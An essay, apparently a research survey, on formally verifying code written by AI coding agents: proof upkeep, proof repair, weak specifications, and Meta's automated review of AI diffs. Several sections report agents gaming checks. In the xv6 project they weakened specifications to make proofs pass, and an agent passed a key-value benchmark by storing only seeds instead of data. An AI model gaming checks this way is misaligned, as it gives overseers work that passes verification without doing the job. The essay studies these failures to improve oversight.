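A verified compiler offers another way to get guarantees about machine code. CompCert translates a C program into assembly through a series of passes. For each pass, there is a proof that the output can only do things that the input was allowed to do. If that is true of every pass, it is true of all of them together:

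```
behaviours of the assembly code  ⊆  behaviours of the C program
provided that the C program cannot go wrong
```

"Going wrong" includes errors such as writing to an invalid address. A proof in separation logic rules out these errors, so one can verify `transfer` in C against its short specification, and CompCert's theorem then implies that the result also holds for the compiled assembly.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported the CompCert compiler and its proofs from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The port covers 21 compiler passes and the theorem that combines them. CompCert's original proof took people years, but the agents had its definitions and theorems to follow. The port therefore shows that agents can rebuild a large proof, which is easier than designing one.

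This route still requires some trust. The theorem assumes that its descriptions of C and assembly are correct, and it doesn't cover the preprocessor, which prepares the C code, or the linker, which assembles the final file. The Lean compiler and an ordinary C compiler also have to compile the Lean version of CompCert correctly. Projects would also have to switch from GCC or Clang, which usually produce faster code.

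Verifying source code has a clear advantage when the code changes repeatedly. If an agent edits one C function and its specification stays the same, the verifier rechecks that function, and the theorem about the compiler applies to the new program without extra work. A proof about a binary applies to one particular file. Adding a single instruction can move all the code after it and change the addresses that other functions use. How much of the proof can be reused depends on how it was written, and the published results all cover fixed versions.

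The effort to verify Rust's standard library works on code that keeps changing. Since November 2024, it has invited anyone to contribute proofs that functions are free of undefined behaviour, which includes most memory errors. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that the project has built four tools, including VeriFast, into continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when programmers change the code. By number of functions, the project is the largest verification campaign reported for a software library. The properties are about as modest as those Claude proved for the 123 libraries, but each function gets its own proof, and a change can trigger the checks again.

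## What happens to a proof when the code changes again?

The proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries each cover one fixed binary, but most software keeps changing. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a small edit to a program can require a large change to its proof. They concluded that the "discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). Whether a small edit requires a large change to the proof depends mostly on what the edit touches.

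### Three kinds of diff

| What the diff changes | What someone must prove again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the body of a function | That the new body meets the old specification | transfer reads the balances in a different order |
| The specification of a function | The function, every call to it, and the calls to any caller whose own specification has to change | transfer no longer allows overdrafts |
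| A shared data structure or the rules for a lock | Every function that relies on the structure's definition or takes the lock, even if nobody edited it | Each account gets its own lock |

Modular verification handles new bodies well, since callers' proofs depend only on the specification. A stronger precondition costs more. Suppose an agent changes the specification of transfer to rule out overdrafts:

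```
old precondition:   a ↦ A * b ↦ B
new precondition:   a ↦ A * b ↦ B,  and n ≤ A
```

The body of transfer needs no new proof, because it already worked for every A. All the work is in the functions that lead to it:

```
pay(a, b, n):
    if *a < n: return "refused"
    transfer(a, b, n)

charge_fee(a, bank):
    transfer(a, bank, 5)

close_month(accounts, bank):
    for each a in accounts: charge_fee(a, bank)
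```

The call in pay still verifies, because the test on the line above establishes n ≤ A. The specification of pay stays the same, so its callers are unaffected.

The proof fails at the call in charge_fee because nothing guarantees that the account holds 5. The agent could add a test like the one in pay, but then charge_fee would sometimes collect no fee, and its postcondition would have to allow for that. Or the agent could add 5 ≤ A to the precondition of charge_fee. Then close_month has to guarantee that every account on its list holds at least 5, and its loop invariant has to state this for all the accounts it hasn't charged yet. Whatever starts close_month can't guarantee this either, since customers may spend their balances down to zero.

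The new condition therefore passes from each function to its callers until it reaches one that can test it while the program runs. A verifier can list every call that needs attention, but someone has to decide what the bank should do about customers who can't pay.

Changing the rules for a lock affects even more code. The lock m owned both accounts, and its invariant was that the balances summed to 120. If each account gets its own lock, neither lock's invariant can constrain the sum, because neither lock owns both accounts. Someone has to design new invariants, probably with ghost state, and every function that used m needs a new proof.

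Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications and invariants was the slowest part of verifying xv6. When they strengthened the specifications of system calls to prove what the echo command prints, each round took about an hour and usually exposed only one problem. Their agents were much better at writing new specifications and proofs than at revising old ones. When asked to record the current processor core in every proof statement, one agent kept rewriting specifications and proofs and never finished.

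Good design can keep such changes small. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, a talk by Klein and Kolanski (2021), recommends hiding details behind abstractions so that proofs elsewhere still work when the details change. They warn that a change that breaks the abstraction itself can require a lot of work, and give support for several processor cores as an example of something hard to hide.

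*Keel* (2026) describes a change that the designers had planned for. Keel is a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, and it keeps its rewriting rules in a table. Each rule has its own proof, and the main proof relies only on every rule in the table being sound. Adding 13 rules meant proving each one sound and making two one-line edits to the proof about the C code.

### Why proofs break when nothing relevant changed

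A proof can also fail after an edit that doesn't change what the program does. *Sundance* (2026) gives the example of renaming a variable. SMT solvers often have to use facts that begin "for every list" or "for every number". They can't try every value, so they choose some by rules of thumb, and a new name or a different order of facts can lead to different choices. The solver may then run out of time on a problem it used to solve in a second.

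In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) found significant instability in solver problems from all three software domains they tested. It was worse for problems that took longer to solve on average, so large proofs are likely to be affected more than small ones.

One cause is how solvers limit their search. Each value a solver tries can produce new expressions to try, so to avoid going on forever, solvers count how many steps each expression is from the original problem. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Deeper Look at Depth* that several leading solvers keep this count in a way that can differ on the same problem. They corrected this in the solver Z3, which cut changes of outcome by 94% on the unstable core of a standard benchmark. *Sundance* lists other remedies, such as removing irrelevant facts before calling the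 solver, but notes that none fully solves the problem.

When a verifier rejects a code agent's diff, the cause may be a bug, a missing lemma, or an unstable solver. Solver instability doesn't make the verifier accept wrong code.

Proofs written for proof assistants break for a different reason. They are scripts of commands that often refer to names or to the shape of the code. For instance, Rocq can name a theorem's assumptions automatically. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that a small change to the theorem can change those names, causing commands that use the old ones to fail.

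*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measured how often proofs in Lean break when the code is refactored. Mandiga and Li made 458 altered versions of 185 small programs, had Lean prove that each version behaves exactly like the original, and reran the old proofs unchanged. When an edit moved all or part of a function's body into a helper function, an average of 4% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of those written by three specialised models.

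Most of the broken proofs needed very little repair. In a typical one, a command replaced the function's name with its body, which now contained only a call to the helper. Adding the helper's name to an existing command fixed 109 of the 139 failures to which this repair applied. The programs were short, and the models had proved fewer than 17% of the original tasks, so the results may differ for proofs about larger programs.

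Proofs about binaries break most easily, because recompiling after any edit can change instructions and addresses throughout the file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that people would be willing to fix all the proofs after every recompilation of xv6. Their agents fixed them within several hours each time, and made the next repair easier by replacing fixed addresses with names and writing scripts to update the rest.

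### Keeping proofs alive for years

The proof of seL4 has survived many changes to the kernel. It began with 200,000 lines and covered one processor architecture. By 2021, according to Klein and Kolanski, it had a million lines, covered three architectures and included deeper security properties. A post on the seL4 mailing list gives new features, simpler interfaces and better performance as the main reasons for changing the kernel. Bug fixes, a common reason for changing other software, aren't a main reason for changing the verified code.

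Another post on the seL4 mailing list reports that this upkeep takes from a day to a few weeks for small updates. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that adding a feature called reply capabilities took about a person-year of re-verification. It also cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs, which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, doubling the length of a specification would make its proof about four times as long.

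Some verification teams cannot keep up with code changes. The Verisoft XT project, which was verifying a microkernel, at first copied every change in the production code into the version it was verifying. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that this took time away from verification, and the project later stopped taking updates.

Amazon has greatly reduced the work of maintaining proofs for s2n, its implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In November 2016 it added the proofs to the automatic checks that run on every proposed change. Over about a year, the system ran the proofs 956 times, and engineers had to update them only three times, each time finishing before the code review did. Many of the runs followed changes to code the proofs don't cover, so fewer than 956 tested whether the proofs still worked after a change to the code they do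 cover.

These proofs last because they contain few steps that an edit can break. The engineers describe a function's inputs, outputs and relevant memory, and a solver analyzes the body again on every run. Rewriting the body or adding unrelated fields to a data structure usually requires no changes to the proof. To keep the runs short, the engineers check the code that authenticates messages only for selected message lengths. This covers far more cases than testing, but it isn't a full proof.

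The engineers also keep a set of deliberately broken versions of s2n and check that the proofs fail on each one. This helps catch a tool or proof that has stopped checking anything.

Amazon similarly merges no change to its cryptographic library AWS-LC until all the proofs pass. Peng reported in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (2024) that about 16 of 616 pull requests in 2023 (2.6%) needed proof fixes. Cryptographic code suits this approach unusually well because public standards fix what the functions must compute and most edits only make them faster, whereas the intended behaviour of a bank's code changes more often.

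### What the Rust contest shows

The contest to verify Rust's standard library has to keep up with a much larger codebase, which has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. Contributors add their proofs to a copy of the library, and the organisers regularly bring in changes from the original. Every pull request to the copy reruns all the proofs. Developers of the original library therefore never wait for a proof, but they may not learn that an edit broke one until the organisers next update the copy.

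For the first year, contributors wrote nearly everything by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that growth in hand-written contracts (Rust's term for specifications) levelled off around October 2025, when the contracts covered only a small part of the library.

Amazon's team then built Autoharness, which generates a small test program for each function it can handle. Another tool, Kani, uses these programs to check each function on all possible inputs, exploring every path up to some number of loop passes. Autoharness generated 16,748 programs, of which 11,970 passed. People had written 725 in fifteen months. When someone edits a function's body, they have no proof script to repair, because Kani's check runs on the current code.

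*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that only 295 of the 11,970 checks involved a contract. The other checks show that a function avoids certain kinds of undefined behaviour, but not that it returns the right answer.

Proofs in separation logic guarantee more and need more upkeep. The VeriFast proof of Rust's linked list directly covers 19 functions and works for lists of any length. VeriFast needs an annotated copy of the code with small changes, such as simpler loops, so the automatic checks have three steps:

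1. VeriFast verifies the annotated copy.
2. Another tool proves that everything the original code can do, the annotated copy can do too. If the copy never misbehaves, neither does the original.
3. A text comparison confirms that this original still matches the current library.

An edit to the linked list makes the third step fail until someone updates the files. Le Blanc and Lam (2025) mention in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* that the project can update VeriFast's copies automatically. They also found that contributors mostly chose Kani when they could, because it was easier. Of the nine challenges solved by then, six used Kani and two used VeriFast.

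Even proofs about unchanged code can become outdated. Rust has no official formal specification yet, and there are competing proposals for its aliasing rules. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* warns that a later decision could invalidate proofs that are sound under today's assumptions.

### Repairing a broken proof

Proof repair means using the old proof and the change that broke it to construct a new proof. Earlier tools handled narrow cases. For example, PUMPKIN PATCH, from 2018, extracts a fix from one repaired proof and applies it to similar ones. Language models can attempt any repair, and a proof checker rejects incorrect proofs.

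In 2025, Dafny's website reported a result on the related task of restoring deleted annotations. A small model, trained on examples and combined with a search, restored enough of them to verify 50.6% of 83 programs. Current agents do better on routine repairs. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of mathematical proofs that AI agents maintain. When the archive moved to a newer version of Lean and its library, 97 of 191 projects stopped compiling. Agents completed 95 of the repair jobs, though combining the results took further work.

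Those upgrades did not change the mathematics, whereas a diff often changes what the program does. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tested this harder case. An agent wrote 12 updates to six Python functions whose old versions already had proofs. GPT-6 Astra then had to prove that each update met its specification and had the required relation to the old version. It succeeded in 14 of 24 attempts when given the old proof, compared with 10 without it.

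The old proof also saved time, raising the number of proofs that worked on the first response from 5 to 12. However, the difference in final success came entirely from one of the six functions. Nobody had filtered the updates for correctness, so some of the failures may have been caused by incorrect updates.

Two other projects repair proofs about compiled code and compilers. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), agents carried proofs about blockchain programs from one version to the next, each in a single session. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs in a compiler and updates the affected correctness proofs as part of the same repair.

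An agent can also make a proof pass by weakening the specification. Early in the xv6 project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put them in separate files. With separate files, a company could let agents rewrite proofs and ask a person to review only the diffs that change a specification.

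### Comparing the new version with the old

Most code has no specification to check a diff against, but it does have a previous version. Regression verification proves a relation between the two versions. The strictest form is equivalence checking, in which the tool must prove that, for every starting state, both versions give the same result and leave the same contents in memory.

This would catch the agent's edit to `transfer` without anyone having to specify self-transfers. In a self-transfer, the old version leaves the balance unchanged and the new one raises it by `n`, so the two are not equivalent.

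Equivalence checking would also have shown that the two versions of memcpy differed on overlapping memory areas. The glibc maintainers could then have treated the difference as a bug or set the tool to assume that the areas never overlap, as the manual requires. Under that assumption, the new version would have passed the check but still broken Flash.

The proof can be automatic for simple edits. In Mandiga and Li's experiment, a fixed list of Lean commands proved that 178 of 179 programs behaved the same after their whole body was moved into a helper function. When an edit swapped two operands, as in changing x + y to y + x, the same commands proved only 50 of 122 cases. Nearly all the failures were in recursive functions, where the proof usually needs induction.

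If the old version meets its specification and the new version always gives the same result, the new version meets the specification too, so nobody has to repair the original proof. Mandiga and Li kept equivalence checks separate from the old proofs because they wanted to measure how often those proofs still work without this help.

Comparing final results isn't enough to show that two versions of the code are equivalent when threads share memory. The edit in which the agent released the lock between the two writes to the accounts left the final balances unchanged when no other thread was running. An equivalence check that considers one thread at a time would accept that edit, even though another thread could read the accounts between the writes and get balances that sum to 90.

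Code proved equivalent to the old version also keeps any bugs that version had, and equivalence is the wrong test when the diff is supposed to change behaviour. The ban on overdrafts should make some transfers fail that used to succeed. One can still prove that nothing changes when n ≤ A, but someone has to state that condition, and it doesn't specify what should happen to the refused transfers.

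### Minutes or months

Rerunning a proof that still works takes only computing time, but a broken proof also needs repair. Infer's developers aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per diff, which gives a rough idea of how long a check can take during code review.

| Project | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keel | Recheck all proofs after adding 13 rules | 4.7 minutes |
| s2n | Rerun the proofs about message authentication | 10 minutes on average |
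| AWS-LC | Rerun all proofs | About 30 minutes |
| xv6 | Agent repairs the proof after a kernel update | Up to several hours |
| seL4 | People update the proof after a small change | A day to a few weeks |
| seL4 | People update the proof for reply capabilities | About a person-year |

Rerunning proofs can be fast enough for code review, or nearly so. Reruns can also cover a lot of code, since *Kani* (2026) reports that the Rust contest checks over 16,000 of Kani's small test programs for every code change. Repairing a proof takes longer, but an agent can do it before submitting the diff, so no reviewer has to wait.

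Other diffs also land during the repair. If one lands every five minutes, 36 will land during a three-hour repair. With modular proofs about source code, this matters only if one of them changes the same function or a specification that the repair relies on. With a proof about a whole binary, each diff produces a new binary, so the repaired proof is out of date before it's finished. The project could instead prove one batch of diffs each night, but then a failure wouldn't show which diff had caused it.

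## Does verified code do what was wanted?

A valid proof shows that code meets its specification if the proof's assumptions are true. The code can still be wrong if the specification requires too little, if no state satisfies the specification's assumptions, if the proof is about a model that differs from the code, or if something the code depends on, such as the compiler, has a bug. Rerunning the proof on every diff doesn't catch these problems, because the proof is valid in each case.

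### Specifications that require too little

Suppose a code agent writes this specification for the bank's transfer function:

{ a ↦ A \* b ↦ B } transfer(a, b, n) { a ↦ − \* b ↦ B + n }

The postcondition fixes the balance of `b` but allows any balance in `a`. The correct function meets this specification, but so do a version that never subtracts `n` from `a` and one that empties `a` completely.

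A frame condition, such as Dafny's "modifies a, b" or the list of cells in a separation-logic precondition, forbids writes to anything it doesn't list, so neither faulty version can change a third account. But only the postcondition can constrain the values written to a and b.

A frame condition can also permit too much. If the agent adds c ↦ − to both the precondition and the postcondition, transfer may overwrite c as well. The longer specification looks more thorough but guarantees less. A caller that relies on c's balance staying the same will fail to verify, but if there is no such caller, the verifier gives no warning.

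Language models often leave out much more than one balance. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of small programming problems, with ten attempts per problem:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
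|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a separately defined requirement | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves that a program finishes and doesn't read past the end of an array, but it proves nothing about the program's answer. The system's prompt probably explains many of the missing postconditions, because its example doesn't have one. The example instead gives sample results, which Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks only when the program runs.

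The last row makes the problem look worse than it is, because a postcondition can be good without referring to a separate definition. Most of the programs also seemed correct. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs provided almost no evidence that the answers were right.

Vempaty and colleagues' system, VCG, rejects programs whose postconditions don't use the separate specification. Even so, 11% of fully verified Rust programs (124 of 1,080) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 15% (229 of 1,545) failed them on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests on the second benchmark, only 41% had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks, which include whether the specification rejects wrong answers.

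Most of these problems ask for a function that returns an answer, so the results show little about specifications for shared state. Specifications for shared state are harder to write in one respect, because the postcondition has to relate the state after the call to the state before it. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 faulty sets of postconditions written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. In 54% of them, the main fault was misuse of the specification language or its libraries, and more than half of the Java mistakes of this kind came from confusing the two states. Such mistakes usually cause an error message, so they are easier to notice than a missing balance.

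Models can also copy a bug from the code into the specification. Suppose an agent reads the faulty version of transfer and describes what it does when both pointers lead to the same account:

{ a ↦ A } transfer(a, a, n) { a ↦ A + n }

When an agent writes a specification from incorrect code, it can include the bug as required behavior, and the code then passes verification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that this is a common reason generated specifications let incorrect programs pass. For all three models tested, more of these specifications were misled by the incorrect code than were merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, 82% were misled by the code. An agent can't make this mistake if it writes the specification before the code exists.

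### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

An agent that wants the bank's monthly routine to cover customers with only one account might write the precondition

main ↦ A \* savings ↦ B, and main = savings

The separating conjunction (`*`) makes the precondition impossible to satisfy, so the Hoare triple is true whatever the code does, and the verifier accepts even code that empties the account.

If another verified function calls this one, the verifier exposes the mistake, because it can't prove the precondition at the call. But an ordinary, unverified scheduling program may start the monthly routine, and then nothing checks the precondition.

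A precondition can also be possible to satisfy but too narrow. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification for it, and a verifier accepted the result. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it would allow the function to turn "b" into "Q".

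The same thing happens when AI systems translate mathematics for a proof assistant. *FaithformBench* (2026) tested eight such systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered versions of them. All the models fine-tuned for the task had high rates of silent correction, in which the system turns a false statement into a provable one. General-purpose models did this much less. In one example from the benchmark, described in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the input was the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became provable.

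One way to detect impossible assumptions is to replace the conclusion with something that shouldn't follow and see whether the proof still works. For code, one can ask the verifier to prove the postcondition 1 = 2. If the proof succeeds, either no state satisfies the precondition or the code never finishes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces this kind of check to 2001 work on model checkers, tools that explore the states a system can reach, and notes that commercial model checkers now run it as a standard step.

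*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem that led the developers to add such a check. They had translated the formal theorem back into ordinary mathematics, and the translation had been judged faithful. A review of the proof then showed that two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other.

If the verifier fails to prove 1 = 2 from a precondition, the precondition may still be contradictory, because verifiers can't prove everything that follows from their assumptions. A single test call that satisfies the precondition shows that it isn't contradictory.

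### Models that don't match the code

Some proofs are about a model of the program that a person or an AI system writes separately from the code. Suppose a model of the bank treats each transfer as a single step. A valid proof can then show that the balances a and b always sum to 120 in the model, even if this is false of the code. The real code writes to a and then to b, and if it does so without a lock, another thread can read balances that sum to 90 between the two writes.

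*SysMoBench* (2025) measures how well language models write such models of real systems in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. It checks whether each TLA+ model compiles, runs, agrees with recorded runs of the real code (conformance), and satisfies given invariants.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, reports scores near 100% for syntax but averages of about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. The developers had once asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude produced a polished model that was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with little specific to Etcd.

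Another error involved a side effect. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service, each server records the others' votes when they elect a leader, and a server's new vote overwrites its old one. The model Claude Sonnet wrote added the new vote to a set and kept the old one, so later steps could count votes that the real system had discarded.

The 46% is for language models without a specialised agent around them. The same researchers have since built Specula, an agent that achieved full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specula* that the agent records runs of the real code and repairs its formal model of the code until the model allows everything in the recordings. A model that allows anything would also pass this test, so Specula also runs a model checker, which rejects models that can reach invalid states.

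Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced every one in the real code. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of them, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. The method doesn't prove that the code is correct, because it checks the model only against recorded behaviour. In one SysMoBench run, a locking operation never occurred in the recorded data, so its part of the model went untested.

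### The database that stopped storing values

A proof also relies on a description of the conditions in which the program will run. A well-known case involving tests rather than a proof shows what can happen when that description is too narrow.

In the first report, from May 2026, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes agents writing key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under each key. After about 12 attempts without progress, one store became about six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, found a random-number generator in the code for reading values. The agent had noticed that the benchmark computed each value from the key and a small seed, so its store kept only the 16-byte seed and recomputed the value at every read. The recomputed values matched the expected ones, so the tests passed.

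A later account simplifies the story slightly. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) reports a talk by Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, and writes that the agent had stopped storing data. The agent did store the seeds, but a customer's own data would have been lost.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they have written down, and the model gap is between the assumed conditions and the real ones. They argue that a proof closes neither. Nobody had written down that the store must keep arbitrary values, and they admit that they hadn't thought to write it.

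A proof could still have caught this shortcut. The sample specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written, and its values are 100 bytes long. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ such values but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so no store that keeps just the seed can return every value correctly. A proof that covered only the benchmark's values would have missed it.

The agents found another shortcut on a different test, whose keys were closely packed whole numbers. The store put each value in a slot given by the last binary digits of its key. With other keys, two values could land in the same slot, and the second would overwrite the first. A frame condition stating that a write leaves the values of all other keys unchanged would rule this out, again provided the proof covers every key.

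Neither condition requires the data to survive a power cut. If people want that, someone has to write it down too.

### The bug underneath lean-zip

Agents have also made a program faster with a proof guarding its behaviour. lean-zip is a compression program written in Lean. One of its theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Agents repeatedly changed the program to speed it up, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. According to Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust, though other libraries were faster still. Predictable test data can't help an agent here, since the theorem covers every input in range. (Two functions that merely copied their input would also satisfy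 this theorem, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.)

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, described an attempt to find bugs in lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent fuzz it. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a serious one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

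To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest such number, the sum wraps around to 23:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit number stores as 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but allows a read of up to n bytes, so the read can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the bug if its header gives this enormous size. When the post appeared, the bug was in every released version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

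The agent also found that a ZIP file with a false size could crash lean-zip by making it request too much memory. This bug was in the code that reads ZIP headers, and nobody had written any proofs about that code.

The experiment is good evidence for verification, since both bugs were outside the proved part. kirancodes.me compares this with a 2011 study of the verified compiler CompCert, which found bugs only in the compiler's unverified parts. But a fault in the trusted base affects every program that depends on it. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the runtime bug, because the proofs assume that the runtime works.

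### Testing a specification

Specifications can be tested, just as programs can. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write Verus specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They then checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid or incorrect ones. Many of the cases that should be rejected came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

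| Model | Passed all good cases | Passed all good and bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The bad cases made a large difference, especially for GPT-5.3 Codex. Asking a language model to judge the specifications was less reliable than testing them. GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, and it approved 49 of them. Specifying a problem was also a separate difficulty from solving it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems it had specified incorrectly. Newer models probably do better, but the test doesn't cover shared memory.

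For a function with side effects, each case needs a state before the call and a state after it. Suppose accounts a, b and c hold 100, 20 and 5, and the bank transfers 30 from a to b. A specification should accept final balances of 70, 50 and 5. The agent's weak specification also accepts 100, 50 and 5, which is wrong because the 30 was never taken from a. It does reject 70, 50 and 0, because c is outside the footprint and so must not change.

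A verifier can also check ordinary tests without running them. When it verifies a test that calls `transfer`, it uses only that function's specification, so if the postcondition omits `a`, it can't prove the assertion that `a` holds 70. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used test assertions this way on 110 programs and exposed weak postconditions that had passed verification. In four programs, the tests didn't reveal a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added statements that were supposed to fail.

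Mutation works in the other direction. One makes small changes to the code, usually harmful ones, and checks whether the verifier still accepts it:

| Change to transfer | Weak specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the write to a | Accepts | Rejects |
| Delete the write to b | Rejects | Rejects |
| Subtract 2n from a instead of n | Accepts | Rejects |
| Swap the second read and the first write | Accepts | Accepts |

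The code still verifies after the last change, even against the full specification, because the change affects only self-transfers, which the precondition excludes. When changed code verifies, someone has to decide whether the specification omits the case by mistake or on purpose. If the precondition can never be met, the code verifies after every change, so mutation also detects that fault.

Rejections can also mislead, since a proof may fail only because its hints no longer fit the code. Amazon applied the same idea in practice with deliberately broken versions of s2n. However, a specification can pass any number of these checks and still allow a mistake that nobody tried.

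### Translation, review and binaries

A language model asked to write a formal model of some code can leave out an error path without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, therefore prefer a tool that translates the code by fixed rules, which removes this source of error. Fixed rules can also be wrong, as the bugs in verifiers built on Viper show. But correcting a rule corrects every translation that uses it, and researchers can prove the rules correct, as they did for CompCert.

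An easier check is to compare the model and the program on random inputs, as Anthropic's team did with its Python interpreter. Agreement on many inputs doesn't prove that the two always agree, and for concurrent code the comparison also has to cover different thread orderings.

Human review is easiest when the specification is short. A reader who knows that money should leave one account and arrive in another can see when a one-line postcondition omits one of the balances. AlphaProof Code relies on this kind of human review for its specifications. Reviewers more often miss requirements that seem too obvious to write down, as the database case showed. Even experts make mistakes in long specifications, as the pKVM team did. Tolmach and Klaus suggest questions to settle before proving anything about a concurrent queue, such as which operations are atomic and whether memory allocation can fail.

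Proving properties of the binary removes the need to trust the compiler and the runtime. An attempt to prove that a compiled version of lean-zip handles every ZIP file safely would fail at the runtime's faulty sum, because the runtime's instructions are part of the program. A proof about the binary would still depend on a description of the processor and the operating system, and that description can be wrong, as the xv6 team's first memory model was. It also wouldn't repair a weak specification, because a compiled transfer that never takes money from account `a` still satisfies a postcondition that doesn't mention `a`'s new balance.

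## Can these tools oversee code agents?

At Meta, many AI-written diffs now land without a person having reviewed them. Adams and colleagues report that significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in one year. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Reviewers get to a shrinking share of diffs within 24 hours, and in some large groups thousands of diffs are waiting.

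Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) lands low-risk diffs automatically and sends the rest to people. Adams and colleagues mention no proofs among its checks, but RADAR shows which decisions a large company already leaves to software, and so where an analyser or a verifier might fit.

### How RADAR reviews a diff

One of the main sources of AI-written diffs is Meta's code agent RACER. It works from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one type of task. A diff from a runbook goes through these stages:

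1. RACER runs its own checks, including the build, the tests and static analysis.
2. RADAR looks at the runbook's record over the past 60 days. The runbook's diffs must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have rejected or reverted them.
3. Fixed rules exclude some diffs, such as those that touch open-source code or code covered by US financial-reporting law.
4. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the diff is to cause an incident. If the runbook has a strong safety record, the diff must be among the safest 50%. Otherwise it must be among the safest 20%.
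5. A language model reads the diff and looks for risks such as logic errors. It must be able to put every change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
6. The diff lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A diff that fails any of RADAR's checks goes to a human reviewer. The build, tests and fixed rules give definite results, while the risk score and language model give estimates. One part of Meta effectively skips the risk score for AI-written diffs and relies on the language model.

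By May 2026, when the paper came out, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, including some written by people, and landed 331,720 of them. It reached 25,000 reviews a day. Engineers reverted these diffs at a third of the rate for other diffs, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth of that for other diffs. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that diffs reviewed by people took more than three times as long.

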